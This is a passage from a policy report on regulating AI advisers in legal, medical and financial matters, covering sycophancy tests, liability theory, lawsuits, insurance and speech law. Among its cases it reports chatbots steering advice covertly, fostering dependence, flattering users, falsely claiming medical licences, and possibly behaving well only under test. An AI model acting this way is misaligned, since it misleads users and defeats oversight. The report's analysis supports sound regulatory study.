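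Some failures don't appear in any single conversation. Suppose two debt lawyers are equally suitable, and one pays the charity for referrals. An impartial adviser would recommend each half the time. If the payments raised the paying lawyer's share to 55%, every individual recommendation would still look reasonable. An examiner would need about 780 cases for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm.

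Published tests of whether models steer advice for the deployer's profit are hard to find. *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) reports that models can covertly steer advice towards their own opinions, so steering towards a sponsor is at least a realistic concern. The regulator could ask for the charity's referral contracts and the adviser's instructions, with a penalty for lying, which would be cheaper than testing.

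The same question would help with dependence, which may take weeks to develop and so can't be observed in a ten-turn conversation with an examiner. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) describes systems that pursue the user's next interaction even when this harms the user's long-term well-being, and reports that people who recognised the flattery still felt drawn to it. A deployer that must state what it rewards would have to disclose whether it trains its adviser on ratings or judges its staff by how long users' sessions last. If OpenAI had been required to explain its new thumbs-up signal to a sceptical outsider, the outsider might have asked what would stop the model from learning to please users.

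Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders who see only the finished model arrive too late, and need the same access as employees. Apollo, which tests AI models itself, is mainly concerned with dangerous incidents during development, but its argument also applies to sycophancy when training causes it. A charity couldn't offer such access, though, because only the developer has it.

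### Which controls could find which failures

The table lists the failures roughly from easiest to hardest to detect before launch. "Tested certification" means a certificate based on the adviser's answers, not on the organisation's procedures.

| Failure | Best evidence before launch | Lightest control that could find it |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with an obvious mistake | Short scripted questions | Tested certification |
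| Giving in to repeated pressure | Long conversations with actors or simulated users | Tested certification |
| Confirming a delusion | Long conversations with and without the delusion | Tested certification |
| Hiding uncertainty | Cases with a vital fact missing, and the model's reasoning if available | Tested certification, with some failures missed |
| Steering users for profit | Contracts, instructions and hundreds of similar cases | Licensing, if the regulator can demand the documents |
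| Encouraging dependence | The deployer's targets and a trial lasting weeks or months | Notification can reveal the targets, but only a long trial can show the effect |
| Behaving well only in tests | Replayed conversations and access to the model's internal workings | None reliably |

Notification can't show how an adviser behaves, but it can make the deployer put its aims in writing. Utah's filing already requires a supplier to explain how it puts users ahead of engagement and profit. Registration could require the same statement.

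An audit for a management certificate like ISO/IEC 42001 might have exposed the gap in OpenAI's process if the auditor had asked which test covered sycophancy, but it wouldn't have shown that the new model was sycophantic. Certification that includes testing the model could have shown this, and its examiners could use the same conversations as a licensing authority. The authority would find more than a private certifier only if the law also gave it access to contracts, instructions and training records that the certifier couldn't demand.

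The main advantage of licensing is that a failed test stops the launch. The authority can also start by granting a restricted permission, as in the first phase of Doctronic's pilot. But an authority relying on the tests OpenAI was using in April 2025 would probably have approved the GPT-4o update. It would also need examiners who could delay approval because an AI adviser with excellent scores seemed slightly off.

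## How well does enforcement after the fact work?

No test before launch will catch every failure. Lawsuits, fines and court orders then have to compensate the people harmed and give other deployers a reason to be more careful. In 1984 the economist Steven Shavell explained when the threat of a lawsuit is enough to make firms careful, and when the state should set safety rules in advance.

### Shavell's model

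Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, considers firms that must decide how much to spend on preventing accidents. Call the spending *x*, the chance of an accident at that level of spending *p*(*x*), and the harm an accident would do *h*. Society does best when a firm keeps the sum of the two costs as low as possible:

*x* + *p*(*x*) × *h*

A firm that always had to pay for the harm it caused would choose that level of care without any rules. But its victims may never sue, or it may have too little money to pay them. If *q* is the chance of a suit and *y* is everything the firm owns, the firm's own costs are only:

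*x* + *q* × *p*(*x*) × (the smaller of *h* and *y*)

A regulator, though, doesn't know how much harm each firm could do, so it sets one standard for all of them, which is too strict for some and too lax for others. Shavell concludes that neither regulation nor liability is always better and that using both is generally best. If firms also face lawsuits, the regulator can set a lower standard, because the fear of damages pushes the most dangerous firms to do more than the standard requires.

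Suppose $60,000 of testing would cut the chance of a serious flaw in an AI debt adviser from 10% to 2%, and the flaw would cost users $3 million. The testing would prevent $240,000 of harm on average, so it is worth doing. But a charity with only $200,000 to lose would save at most $16,000 by testing, even if every victim sued. A rich company whose victims recover only a tenth of their losses would save $24,000. Neither has a financial reason to spend $60,000 on testing. A legal duty to test would solve both problems, but it might make a tiny deployer spend $60,000 to prevent $24,000 of harm.

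### Applying the model to AI advice

Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identifies four considerations for choosing between liability after harm and regulation beforehand: whether firms or officials know more about the risk, whether firms can pay for the harm, whether victims will sue, and what each method costs to run.

Firms usually understand their own risks better than officials do, which is a reason to rely on lawsuits. A debt charity knows what instructions it gave its AI adviser and what users complain about. But it doesn't know how the developer trained the model, and even OpenAI didn't realise how much its GPT-4o update flattered users until after the release. An authority that collected incident reports from many deployers might know more about a shared fault than any single deployer.

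A start-up with one product often couldn't compensate even a few tenants who lost their homes, though a large AI company easily could. The start-up's owners could also close it and open another company. The problem is worse when the same mistake affects many users. In the earlier example, one missing rule about old debts cost users $30 million.

Lawsuits are a poor check on bad AI advice mainly because many of the people it harms are unlikely to sue. A tenant who never learns that he had a defence won't sue over the advice that missed it, and one who does find out is unlikely to pay a lawyer to recover a $1,500 deposit. A suit is much more likely when somebody dies and relatives find the person's conversations with the AI on a phone.

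Enforcement after the fact can cost less than licensing because courts spend nothing on deployers that never hurt anyone, while a licensing office has to examine every applicant. But each lawsuit is expensive, so this saves money mainly when harms are rare and serious. For common, small losses, it would be cheaper to let an agency order refunds for everyone at once, as the SEC did for lost tax savings in its settlement with Betterment.

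### The cases so far

The table covers five American actions over what chatbots tell their users or what companies claim about them.

| Action | Conduct | Complaint | Outcome or status | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Trade Commission against DoNotPay | Sales of a "robot lawyer", including to subscribers from 2021 to 2023 | September 2024 | Final order in February 2025 | Up to four years from the earliest of those subscriptions |
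| Families against OpenAI | Suicides and other harm; Adam Raine died in April 2025 | August 2025 in the Raine case | Pending in December 2026, with 33 suits coordinated | 20 months since Adam Raine's death |
| Nippon Life against OpenAI | Help with court filings from early 2025 | March 2026 | Pending in October 2026 | More than a year and a half |
| Pennsylvania against Character.AI | A chatbot character's claim to be a licensed doctor, recorded by April 2026 | May 2026 | No ruling announced | Seven months since the complaint |
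| Eight states against OpenAI | ChatGPT's design and claims about its safety | October 2026 | Pending | Less than two months since the complaint |

Only the DoNotPay case has finished. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, charged that the company had never tested whether its "AI lawyer" performed as well as a human one and had hired no lawyers to check the quality of its legal features. DoNotPay settled without admitting or denying the charges, according to ABA Journal's *'Robot lawyer' website DoNotPay settles FTC claims it couldn't deliver on promises*. MLex's *US FTC finalizes order over bogus 'robot lawyer' AI claims* (2025) dates the order to 11 February 2025. It required DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023. Someone who had relied on a faulty document in early 2021 might have waited four years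 for a warning.

The FTC had a fairly easy case against DoNotPay because the company had claimed that its service worked like a human lawyer, and the agency could demand evidence for that. The order stops the company from making such claims without evidence, but it doesn't set a standard for the advice itself. A company that sold equally poor advice under a modest description would have given the agency much less to disprove.

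A simple filing requirement could have exposed the problem sooner. Utah's law on mental health chatbots requires suppliers that want its legal protection to file a description of their testing. Under a similar law for legal tools, DoNotPay would have had to admit that it did no such testing, lie to the state, or give up the protection.

### Who sues, and what they have to prove

The plaintiff in the Nippon Life case is the insurer, not the person who took ChatGPT's advice. A woman had settled a disability claim with the insurer in January 2024, and a year later her lawyer told her she couldn't reopen it. According to Kalish (2026), in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, the insurer alleges that she then asked ChatGPT whether the lawyer had "gaslit" her, and that it agreed. She dismissed her lawyers and eventually sent the courts more than 60 filings, all allegedly written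 by ChatGPT.

If those allegations are true, the woman was also a victim of the chatbot's sycophancy, but any damages would go to the insurer. Nippon Life could afford to sue and had legal bills as evidence of its losses. Relying on lawsuits like this is a poor way to choose which bad advice gets punished, because a chatbot that talks people out of good claims saves their opponents money, which gives those opponents no reason to complain.

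*Chatbots Open a Legal Can of Worms Over Liability, Ethics and Procedure* (Brown, 2026) reports that Nippon Life is seeking $300,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages. Large punitive awards can make up for victims who never sue. Nippon Life's total demand is about 34 times its claimed loss, which would make the defendant bear the full cost of its mistakes if only one victim in 34 ever recovered anything. However, nobody knows how many similar losses go unpaid.

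OpenAI replies that ChatGPT is "not a 'person'" but a statistical tool, and so can't practise law. Nippon Life answers that OpenAI is the defendant and is responsible for its tool. Kalish points out that Nippon Life relied on an older law written for individuals, although Illinois's 1917 law against corporations providing legal services seems to fit the facts better. The court could therefore rule for OpenAI without settling whether an AI company can be guilty of unlicensed practice, which a legislature could settle with one sentence in a statute.

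The families' suits mostly treat ChatGPT as a dangerous product. The claims by the parents of Adam Raine, who died at 16, include negligence and strict product liability, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). Under strict liability, a family has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the company was careless.

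Causation is likely to be the hardest part. OpenAI says that ChatGPT directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he told it he'd had suicidal thoughts for years before using it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). Both could be true even if the chatbot made his condition worse. The court will have a written record of the conversations, which it would rarely have after a talk with a friend or a therapist, but the record can't show what he would have done without the chatbot.

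These cases have moved slowly. In February 2026 a judge agreed to coordinate 12 suits and paused them until a trial judge was assigned (MLex, *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court*, 2026). The court approved a leadership team for the plaintiffs' lawyers in August (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). By 1 December the number of coordinated suits had reached 33 (The San Francisco Focal, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026). Tech Justice Law, which represents some of the plaintiffs, alleges that OpenAI rushed GPT-4o to market without meaningful safety testing, but any verdict on that claim will come several generations of models later.

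Companies sometimes change their products long before a verdict. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a list of safeguards it hoped to improve. Character.AI restricted minors' access in autumn 2025, and in early 2026 it and Google agreed to settle a Florida case over dangerous interactions, Hoodline (2026) reports. The time to a judgment therefore overstates how long users wait for improvements. But a company acting under the threat of a lawsuit chooses its own remedy and may choose an inexpensive one. OpenAI put the duty on users in October 2025, when it changed its terms to prohibit them from using ChatGPT for tailored legal advice, according to the complaint from Nippon Life (2026).

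People have also begun to sue over medical advice from AI. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege ChatGPT designed a schedule for her to reduce the medication that was keeping her alive. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes a man who says ChatGPT's advice led him to delay care until he had a massive blood clot in his lungs. The epilepsy case may be easier to prove than most, because a dosing schedule is specific and a neurologist can say whether it was dangerous.

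### When a state sues

A state can act for people who don't know they were harmed or can't afford a lawyer. Pennsylvania's medical practice law also lets a court stop unlicensed practice without proof that anyone was injured, so the state can act after a service launches but before it harms anyone.

The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) describes an investigation that took little effort. An investigator opened a free account on Character.AI, where users create chatbot characters for others to talk to. He searched for "psychiatry", chose a character called Emilie and said he felt sad, empty and tired. The character mentioned depression and offered to book an assessment. When he asked, it claimed to have a Pennsylvania licence and gave him a false number. By mid-April, users had interacted with Emilie about 45,500 times.

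Character.AI says its characters are fictional and that every chat carries a prominent disclaimer telling users not to rely on them for professional advice, according to Bloomberg Law's *Character.AI Sued by Pennsylvania for Unlawful Medical Practice* (2026). The disclaimer is weak protection if a character contradicts it when a user asks directly. Someone who reads that the characters aren't real people might still believe one that supplies a licence number.

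The suit had little visible effect on competitors. About a month later, the news organisation Spotlight PA repeated the investigation on other services. White (2026) reported in *As Pennsylvania Cracks Down on AI* that characters on Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI all gave false Pennsylvania medical licence numbers when prompted. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini did not claim to be licensed in the same circumstances.

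This was a hard test of deterrence, because no court had ruled and companies had had only a month to change their products. The reporter was also looking for bad answers. Replika's character at first declined to give advice and suggested a healthcare provider. It gave a licence number only after the reporter told the character it was a doctor. Still, a company could check for this fault in an afternoon, and the whole industry could have learned what to look for from the Pennsylvania suit.

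An entry control would have given the state a list of services, so officials could have written to every operator on the day they found the problem. They could also have required each operator to show that its characters wouldn't claim to hold a licence. Nobody could examine each of the more than 18 million characters on Character.AI before it appeared, but an examiner could create a few hundred characters and check whether the company's safeguards stopped them from making that claim.

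The eight state suits against OpenAI are broader. The states allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to imitate compassion, and misled people about its safety. Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separately on 14 October 2026, almost 18 months after OpenAI withdrew the flattering GPT-4o update. They used the same outside lawyers, and their suits share long identical passages, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026).

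The states want penalties, damages and orders that would make OpenAI change how ChatGPT works. Some also want to restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that they are aligned with human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). A judge who granted that would be imposing something close to licensing on one company, without a licensing authority's staff or tests. Eight courts could also impose eight different sets of conditions. Levy's *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the Associated Press it wants policies that apply to the entire industry, "not just one company". OpenAI has an interest in saying so, but the Pennsylvania test supports the point.

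### What medical devices suggest

Medical devices offer better evidence on this choice because regulators have tried different combinations of checks before sale and enforcement afterwards.

Rogers's study, described earlier, is the most favourable to enforcement after the fact. Injuries fell after the FDA lifted most requirements for lower-risk devices. This fits Shavell's model, because the manufacturers then had more to fear from lawsuits. The model also predicts Rogers's finding that larger firms improved most.

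Grennan and Town compared how Europe and the United States regulate coronary stents, the small tubes that hold arteries open. European regulators required less evidence before allowing stents on to the market. In their model, the American requirements came close to maximising total benefit, while Europe would have gained from more testing. Better monitoring after sale would have brought further benefits. Like Shavell, they give a reason to combine controls before and after market entry.

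A 2025 study of recalls shows that authorisation doesn't end the need for enforcement. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Patel and colleagues examined 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised. Sixty of them were recalled a total of 182 times, and about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Errors in diagnosis or measurement were the most common cause.

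Most of the recalled devices had reached the market without a clinical trial. The FDA usually clears AI devices because they resemble older products, so the study is better evidence against weak pre-market checks than against pre-market checks in general. The recalls also show post-market oversight working as intended. A device with no recalls may be safe, or nobody may have looked closely at how it performs.

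AI advice resembles these devices in that one design serves many people, a fault can affect all of them, and companies learn a lot after launch. But a chatbot is much easier to recall than a stent. OpenAI needed only about a day to restore the previous version of GPT-4o once it had decided to.

The differences mostly make enforcement harder for AI advice than for medical devices. Device makers have to report serious injuries and malfunctions to the FDA, and doctors can often recognise when a device has failed. Someone who uses an AI adviser may not know the advice was wrong, and usually has nowhere to report it. A stent is also clearly a product, whereas American courts are still deciding how product law applies to a chatbot's words. A state that dropped checks on AI advice before establishing reporting duties and clear liability rules couldn't expect the results Rogers found.

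### Insurance and bonds

Compulsory insurance combines entry control with enforcement after the fact. A deployer would need a policy before launch, but the insurer would pay out only if users were harmed and claimed. The insurer would therefore have a reason to examine the AI adviser, charge more for a risky one and refuse a dangerous one, and the state wouldn't need to employ the examiners.

In the earlier example, the charity had $200,000 to lose and a possible flaw that would cost users $3 million. If the charity had to carry $3 million of insurance and every victim claimed, $60,000 of testing would cut the insurer's expected payments by $240,000. The insurer could pay for the tests and still expect to save $180,000.

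However, insurance doesn't help with victims who never claim. If claims recovered only a tenth of users' losses, the same testing would save the insurer $24,000, which is less than the testing costs, so the insurer would have no reason to insist on it. Testing pays for itself only if claims recover at least a quarter of the losses. An adviser that flattered people into giving up good legal claims might be very cheap to insure, because few of them would ever find out that their claims were good. Insurers will therefore probably ask more about deadlines and drug doses than about sycophancy.

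A policy also has a limit. If the mistake about old debts cost users $30 million, $3 million of cover would pay each of them a tenth of what they lost. Raising the limit would help, but shared mistakes are hard to insure, and insurers have little history to price from. If no insurer would cover AI therapy, for example, a duty to insure would in effect ban it, even though no legislature had voted to do so.

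A bond is a simpler arrangement. A guarantor, often an insurance company, promises to pay customers up to a fixed sum if the deployer breaks its obligations, then recovers the money from the deployer. This protects customers well when a company takes subscriptions and disappears. A $50,000 bond could refund 500 people who had each paid $100, but it would do little for a patient with a permanent injury.

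A state could require a bond from any deployer that charges its users, and insurance from those whose mistakes could cause someone to lose their home or be seriously injured. Small charities might buy a joint policy through a national association, which could also run one set of tests for all of them. Insurers would care about hidden mistakes only if more users made claims, so the state could require a deployer that finds a fault to tell the affected users how to claim.

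## Can entry controls reach general-purpose chatbots?

Garfield, Doctronic and the debt charity each set out to give advice in a single field. The owner of a general-purpose chatbot sells an assistant for any use, and the chatbot gives legal, medical and financial advice because people ask for it. Utah's legal sandbox attracted few AI services, partly because chatbots like these reached the public without joining it. Most other entry controls don't cover these chatbots either.

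### How they stay outside the rules

Whether medical device law applies depends on a product's stated purpose, so it rarely covers general assistants. A company that advertises its chatbot for general tasks, such as recipes and spreadsheets, hasn't claimed that it treats disease, even if millions of people describe their symptoms to it.

Rules on legal practice depend on who gives the advice and, in some states, on whether they pose as a lawyer. Where posing as a lawyer is the only offence, the owner of a chatbot that calls itself an AI does not commit it. New York's rules are broader. The state can sue "any person, partnership, corporation, or association" for unlawful practice, which includes advice "directed to particular clients", as the Second Circuit explained in *Upsolve, Inc. v. James* (2025). OpenAI's argument that ChatGPT isn't a person would be weaker there, because the state could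 sue the company. It is less clear whether someone who types a question into a chatbot is the company's client, or whether a company gives advice that none of its staff wrote.

Lawsuits have done little to resolve this. Hickey describes two earlier suits, one by a law firm and one by a customer, that accused DoNotPay of unlicensed practice. A court dismissed the law firm's suit because the firm had no standing to sue, and the customer's suit ended in a settlement.

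A disclaimer such as "This is not medical or legal advice" helps a company under both the medical and the legal rules. It supports the company's claim that it never intended to treat anyone, and in Texas a similar sentence excludes software from the definition of legal practice.

### More testing, more control

Suppose two companies use the same model. One builds an adviser for people with asthma, tests it with 300 actors, fixes the faults and advertises it for asthma. The other sells a general assistant and has never tested it on asthma. A woman too breathless to finish a sentence could get the same reply from either. The first company has probably made a medical device and needs the FDA's permission to sell it, while the second probably hasn't. The testing may count against the first company, because a published trial on asthma is good evidence of what it intends its software to do.

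The law has reason to consider a product's purpose, because people may trust an asthma adviser more than a general assistant, and a rule for every product that might mention asthma would also cover search engines. But purpose is a poor guide to how people will use a chatbot that 40 million people a day consult about their health, even if it works well for a thermometer.

### Counting actual use

A law could apply to chatbots according to how many people use them for advice, whatever the company says about them in its terms of service or elsewhere. For example, any service that advised more than 100,000 people a month on their health, a number ChatGPT would reach in about four minutes, might have to register and test itself.

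Smaller services are harder to count. A chat app might have two million conversations a month, 10,000 of them about legal disputes. If its software recognises 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it will count 28,900 legal conversations, almost three times the true number. Staff could correct the figure by reading a random sample, but that would intrude on users' privacy. A company might also undercount on purpose, so the regulator would need the power to check.

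A threshold would give a company just below it a reason to refuse legal questions, which would leave some users with no help. It would also exempt small services, including dangerous ones in their first months. Still, it is the only one of the four approaches that would reliably cover the biggest assistants as deployers.

### Duties on the developer

A legislature could instead require developers to test their models for dangerous advice and sycophancy, publish the results and report serious incidents. These requirements would cover a model whether it was used in a general assistant or a specialised adviser. Small deployers could also use the published results to compare models before choosing one.

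But a model's results don't show how a finished service will behave, because the deployer's instructions can make it much more or less sycophantic. Duties on developers would therefore have to supplement checks on the deployer.

Downloadable models are harder to control. A developer can test a model before release but can't withdraw copies afterwards, and anyone with modest skills can retrain a copy to remove its safeguards. Some developers are abroad or anonymous. A duty to publish test results would still do some good. For example, a charity choosing a model for lonely people ought to know whether the model tends to confirm delusions, as some small downloadable models do.

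### Duties that come with a feature

A law could apply when a company adds a dedicated health service like ChatGPT Health, connects its chatbot to medical records or bank accounts, or offers to fill in court forms. Officials could see these features without reading anyone's conversations, and the company would have chosen to build them.

Entry controls that apply only to a dedicated feature, such as a health section, are weak because people can ask the same question in the ordinary chat window. A company could also remove the health section without changing the model's answers. Defining the feature by its function rather than its name would help a little. Connecting to a hospital's records is a fairly specific function, but accepting photographs is not, and a debt adviser needs only a photograph of the court papers.

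### Banning professional titles alone

The narrowest approach is to ban chatbots from claiming to be doctors, lawyers or therapists, as California does and New York's amended S7263 would. Such a ban would apply to every deployer, however small, and an official could check compliance in minutes. It would cover the chatbot characters that gave false licence numbers to journalists and Pennsylvania's investigator.

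A rule requiring chatbots to disclose that they are AI would hardly affect ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which already seem to comply. A chatbot could tell a tenant that it is an AI and still give him the wrong deadline.

| Approach | What it would catch | What it would miss | A small deployer running a downloaded model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold based on use | The large assistants, whatever they claim to be for | New and small services | Usually exempt |
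| Duties on the developer | Faults in the model that many services share | Faults that come from the deployer's instructions | Covered only through tests before the model's release |
| Duties that come with a feature | Health sections, links to records, court forms | The same advice in an ordinary chat | Covered if it offers the feature and officials can find it |
| Ban on professional titles | False claims to hold a licence | Bad advice from a chatbot that admits it is an AI | Covered, if officials can find it |

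If someone runs a downloaded model on his own laptop, there is no deployer, so only the developer's tests before release could protect him.

### Is advice protected speech?

An American legislature that adopted any of these approaches would also have to consider the First Amendment's protection of speech. If a law restricts speech because of its topic or message, courts normally apply strict scrutiny. The government must then prove that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and it rarely succeeds. A law that restricts speech for other reasons faces intermediate scrutiny, which requires the government to show that the law serves an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary.

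The Upsolve case tested which standard applies to legal advice. New York argued that its practice rules regulated conduct, because a person applies the law to a client's facts before saying anything. In September 2025 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont, rejected that argument. It held that the rules restricted speech, since the state would be unlikely to prosecute a volunteer who worked out advice but never gave it. But the court required only intermediate scrutiny, because it found that the rules were neutral about content and applied equally to people advising creditors or debtors, whatever the advice.

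Judge Lewis Kaplan applied that standard on 5 March 2026 and dismissed the case, as Bloomberg Law's *New York Defeats Debt Counseling Group’s Free Speech Lawsuit* (2026) reports. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Upholds New York's Limits on Unauthorized Practice of Law* (2026) reprints much of his reasoning. Upsolve could publish its whole training guide online, including advice on when to raise each defence, but could not advise individuals on their own cases, where people are most likely to rely on bad advice. Kaplan called Upsolve's promise that its volunteers would be reliable "beside the point", because the court had to consider everyone who might want to give such advice.

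On 30 March, the Supreme Court declined to review the appeals court's decision, according to Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Declines to Hear Debt Group's Free Speech Suit* (2026). Upsolve has appealed again. In *Upsolve v. James* (2026), a brief supporting Upsolve, Berry and Greenberg argue that the rules do depend on content, because a volunteer may discuss financial strategies for a debt but not its legal implications. A chatbot could easily discuss both in one paragraph.

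An AI adviser is on the restricted side of Kaplan's line because it responds to one person's facts. His ruling is therefore encouraging for a state that wants to license AI legal advice, but less so for one that wants to ban it. Kaplan stressed that anyone can qualify to give individual advice by getting a licence, and that volunteers could do so without one if they had two semesters of law school and a place in an approved programme run by lawyers. An AI system can't take either route, so a state would probably have a stronger case if it offered deployers a realistic way to qualify.

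The Second Circuit also left open whether drafting court papers counts as speech or as conduct. If it is conduct, a state could more easily regulate a chatbot that writes a tenant's defence than one that explains which defence to use. These cases concerned human speakers, and courts may decide that a chatbot's replies have less protection, or that the relevant right belongs to its owner or its users.

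### The Supreme Court on talk therapy

The Supreme Court decided *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026) the day after it declined to hear Upsolve's case. Colorado had banned licensed counsellors from trying to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity, but allowed them to support a minor's gender transition. The Court held, by eight votes to one, that the ban restricted speech based on viewpoint when applied to a counsellor who only talked to her clients. It reasoned that calling the speech "treatment" didn't turn it into conduct, and that professionals' speech is not a separate category with less protection.

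The ruling doesn't abolish professional licences. The Supreme Court observed that licensing laws have traditionally dealt with people's qualifications, not their opinions. It also said malpractice suits are different, because a patient who sues must prove that a breach of duty caused an injury. Justice Elena Kagan, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, wrote separately that a viewpoint-neutral law on health advice would raise a harder question.

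This affects what a regulator can safely include in a test for AI advisers. A test that required a chatbot to take the official side of a medical controversy would be open to challenge. It would be much safer to test whether the chatbot asks about other medicines before suggesting ibuprofen. A good test for sycophancy would also be much safer. Examiners would ask the same question twice, posing as users who hope for opposite answers, and compare the replies, so the government wouldn't have to say which opinion is right.

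A lower federal court has already applied the ruling to a licence requirement. Elizabeth Brokamp, a counsellor licensed in Virginia, wanted to treat clients in Washington, DC, by video. In June 2026 the court decided that the District couldn't make her get another licence, according to NASW's *Federal Court Applies Chiles v. Salazar to Teletherapy Licensing Challenge*. The requirement failed even intermediate scrutiny, because the District hadn't adequately explained why protecting its residents required an experienced, licensed counsellor to get a second licence.

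The decision applies only to Brokamp, but a deployer could make a similar argument. If Utah had licensed an AI therapist after thorough tests, and another state required its own full licence, the deployer could ask what the second state's tests added. States could avoid the problem by recognising one another's tests.

The Supreme Court hasn't yet said how the ruling affects licences in general. Suderman (2026), of the Institute for Justice, which represents the challengers, reports that in April the Court declined to hear other challenges to licensing laws that restrict who can supply images and information. Those refusals don't decide whether the challengers were right.

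### New York's vetoed warning

On 20 November 2026, Governor Hochul vetoed an accuracy-warning bill, one of the few bills that would have covered general-purpose chatbots directly. Campbell reports that she objected to its breadth and wrote that it "may present constitutional and pragmatic challenges".

Courts are generally more lenient when a law only requires a business to disclose uncontroversial facts about what it sells, and *Chiles* repeats this exception. A warning that a chatbot can get legal deadlines wrong would probably qualify. The same warning beneath a poem or a film scene is harder to justify. A bill that required the warning only for questions about law, health and money would avoid that problem, but companies would then need software to recognise those questions, and it would make the errors described above.

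The practical loss is small. ChatGPT already displays such a notice. Grok has one in its terms of service but not on the screen where users type. One of the sponsors, Clyde Vanel, hopes to agree a new version with the governor in 2027.

### Federal attempts to override state laws

President Trump's administration has spent a year trying to stop states from regulating AI, but Congress hasn't passed a law to do so. A December 2025 executive order set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to withhold some broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). In March the White House asked Congress for a single "minimally burdensome" standard.

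The FTC followed in July with a proposed policy statement. The agency argues that federal law on deceptive business practices can override state laws that make companies alter AI output, citing Colorado's AI Act as an example. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, replied that the FTC has no such power and that its plan would itself breach the First Amendment by making the agency a judge of accuracy (EFF (2026)).

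Even if courts accepted the FTC's theory, it would threaten some controls on advice much more than others. A state rule that makes a chatbot withhold correct medical information from anyone without a prescription would be easier to attack than one that makes a deployer test whether its chatbot gets deadlines right, because the testing rule doesn't require the chatbot to say anything false. The law firm Spencer Fane notes that the proposal doesn't treat ordinary AI mistakes as deception, though overstating a system's accuracy could be deceptive. Federal law would therefore leave most bad advice unpunished if state rules disappeared.

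Pressure can lead a state to weaken an AI law without a court ruling. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's AI Act, and in May, before any judge had ruled, the state replaced it with a weaker law based on notices. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that other states were increasingly passing AI laws despite the president's warning.

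The leading bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, is narrower. An earlier draft would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The July version would stop states from placing new duties on developers over catastrophic risks from the most powerful models, according to Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026). These duties cover risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. States could still regulate deployers and users, and protect children.

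Under that bill, a threshold based on use, a feature rule and a ban on titles would probably survive if they applied to deployers. A duty to test models for sycophancy might also survive, because flattery isn't usually a catastrophic risk, but a developer could plausibly contest it in court. OpenAI both develops and deploys ChatGPT, so a careful legislature would impose the duties on whoever offers the chatbot to the public.

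In November, Trahan, one of the bill's two sponsors, proposed letting states keep any law that protects people more than the federal one. The bill goes to a Democratic House in January 2027. Broadband Breakfast asks who would decide which laws are more protective. That could be hard to decide if a state had banned something that federal law only required companies to test.

### Britain has the power

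British governments face neither of these obstacles. The Treasury can add to the list of regulated financial activities by an order that Parliament approves, and the Lord Chancellor can extend the list of reserved legal activities if the Legal Services Board recommends it. Human rights law protects expression but allows proportionate restrictions to protect health or other people's rights. A court could quash an order that went too far, but it can't strike down an Act of Parliament.

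Britain could require authorisation for any chatbot that more than 100,000 British users ask for pensions advice, but so far the FCA has only asked for better disclaimers. Ministers may fear losing useful products or discouraging investment, and they would still have to enforce the rule against companies based abroad.

In England, the gap between the rules for specialised AI advisers and those for general-purpose chatbots is smaller in law, because a charity's AI housing adviser and a general-purpose chatbot can both give most legal advice without a licence. In finance, the gap is as wide as in American medicine, because a specialised AI pensions adviser probably needs authorisation and a general-purpose chatbot that reads the same pension statement doesn't.
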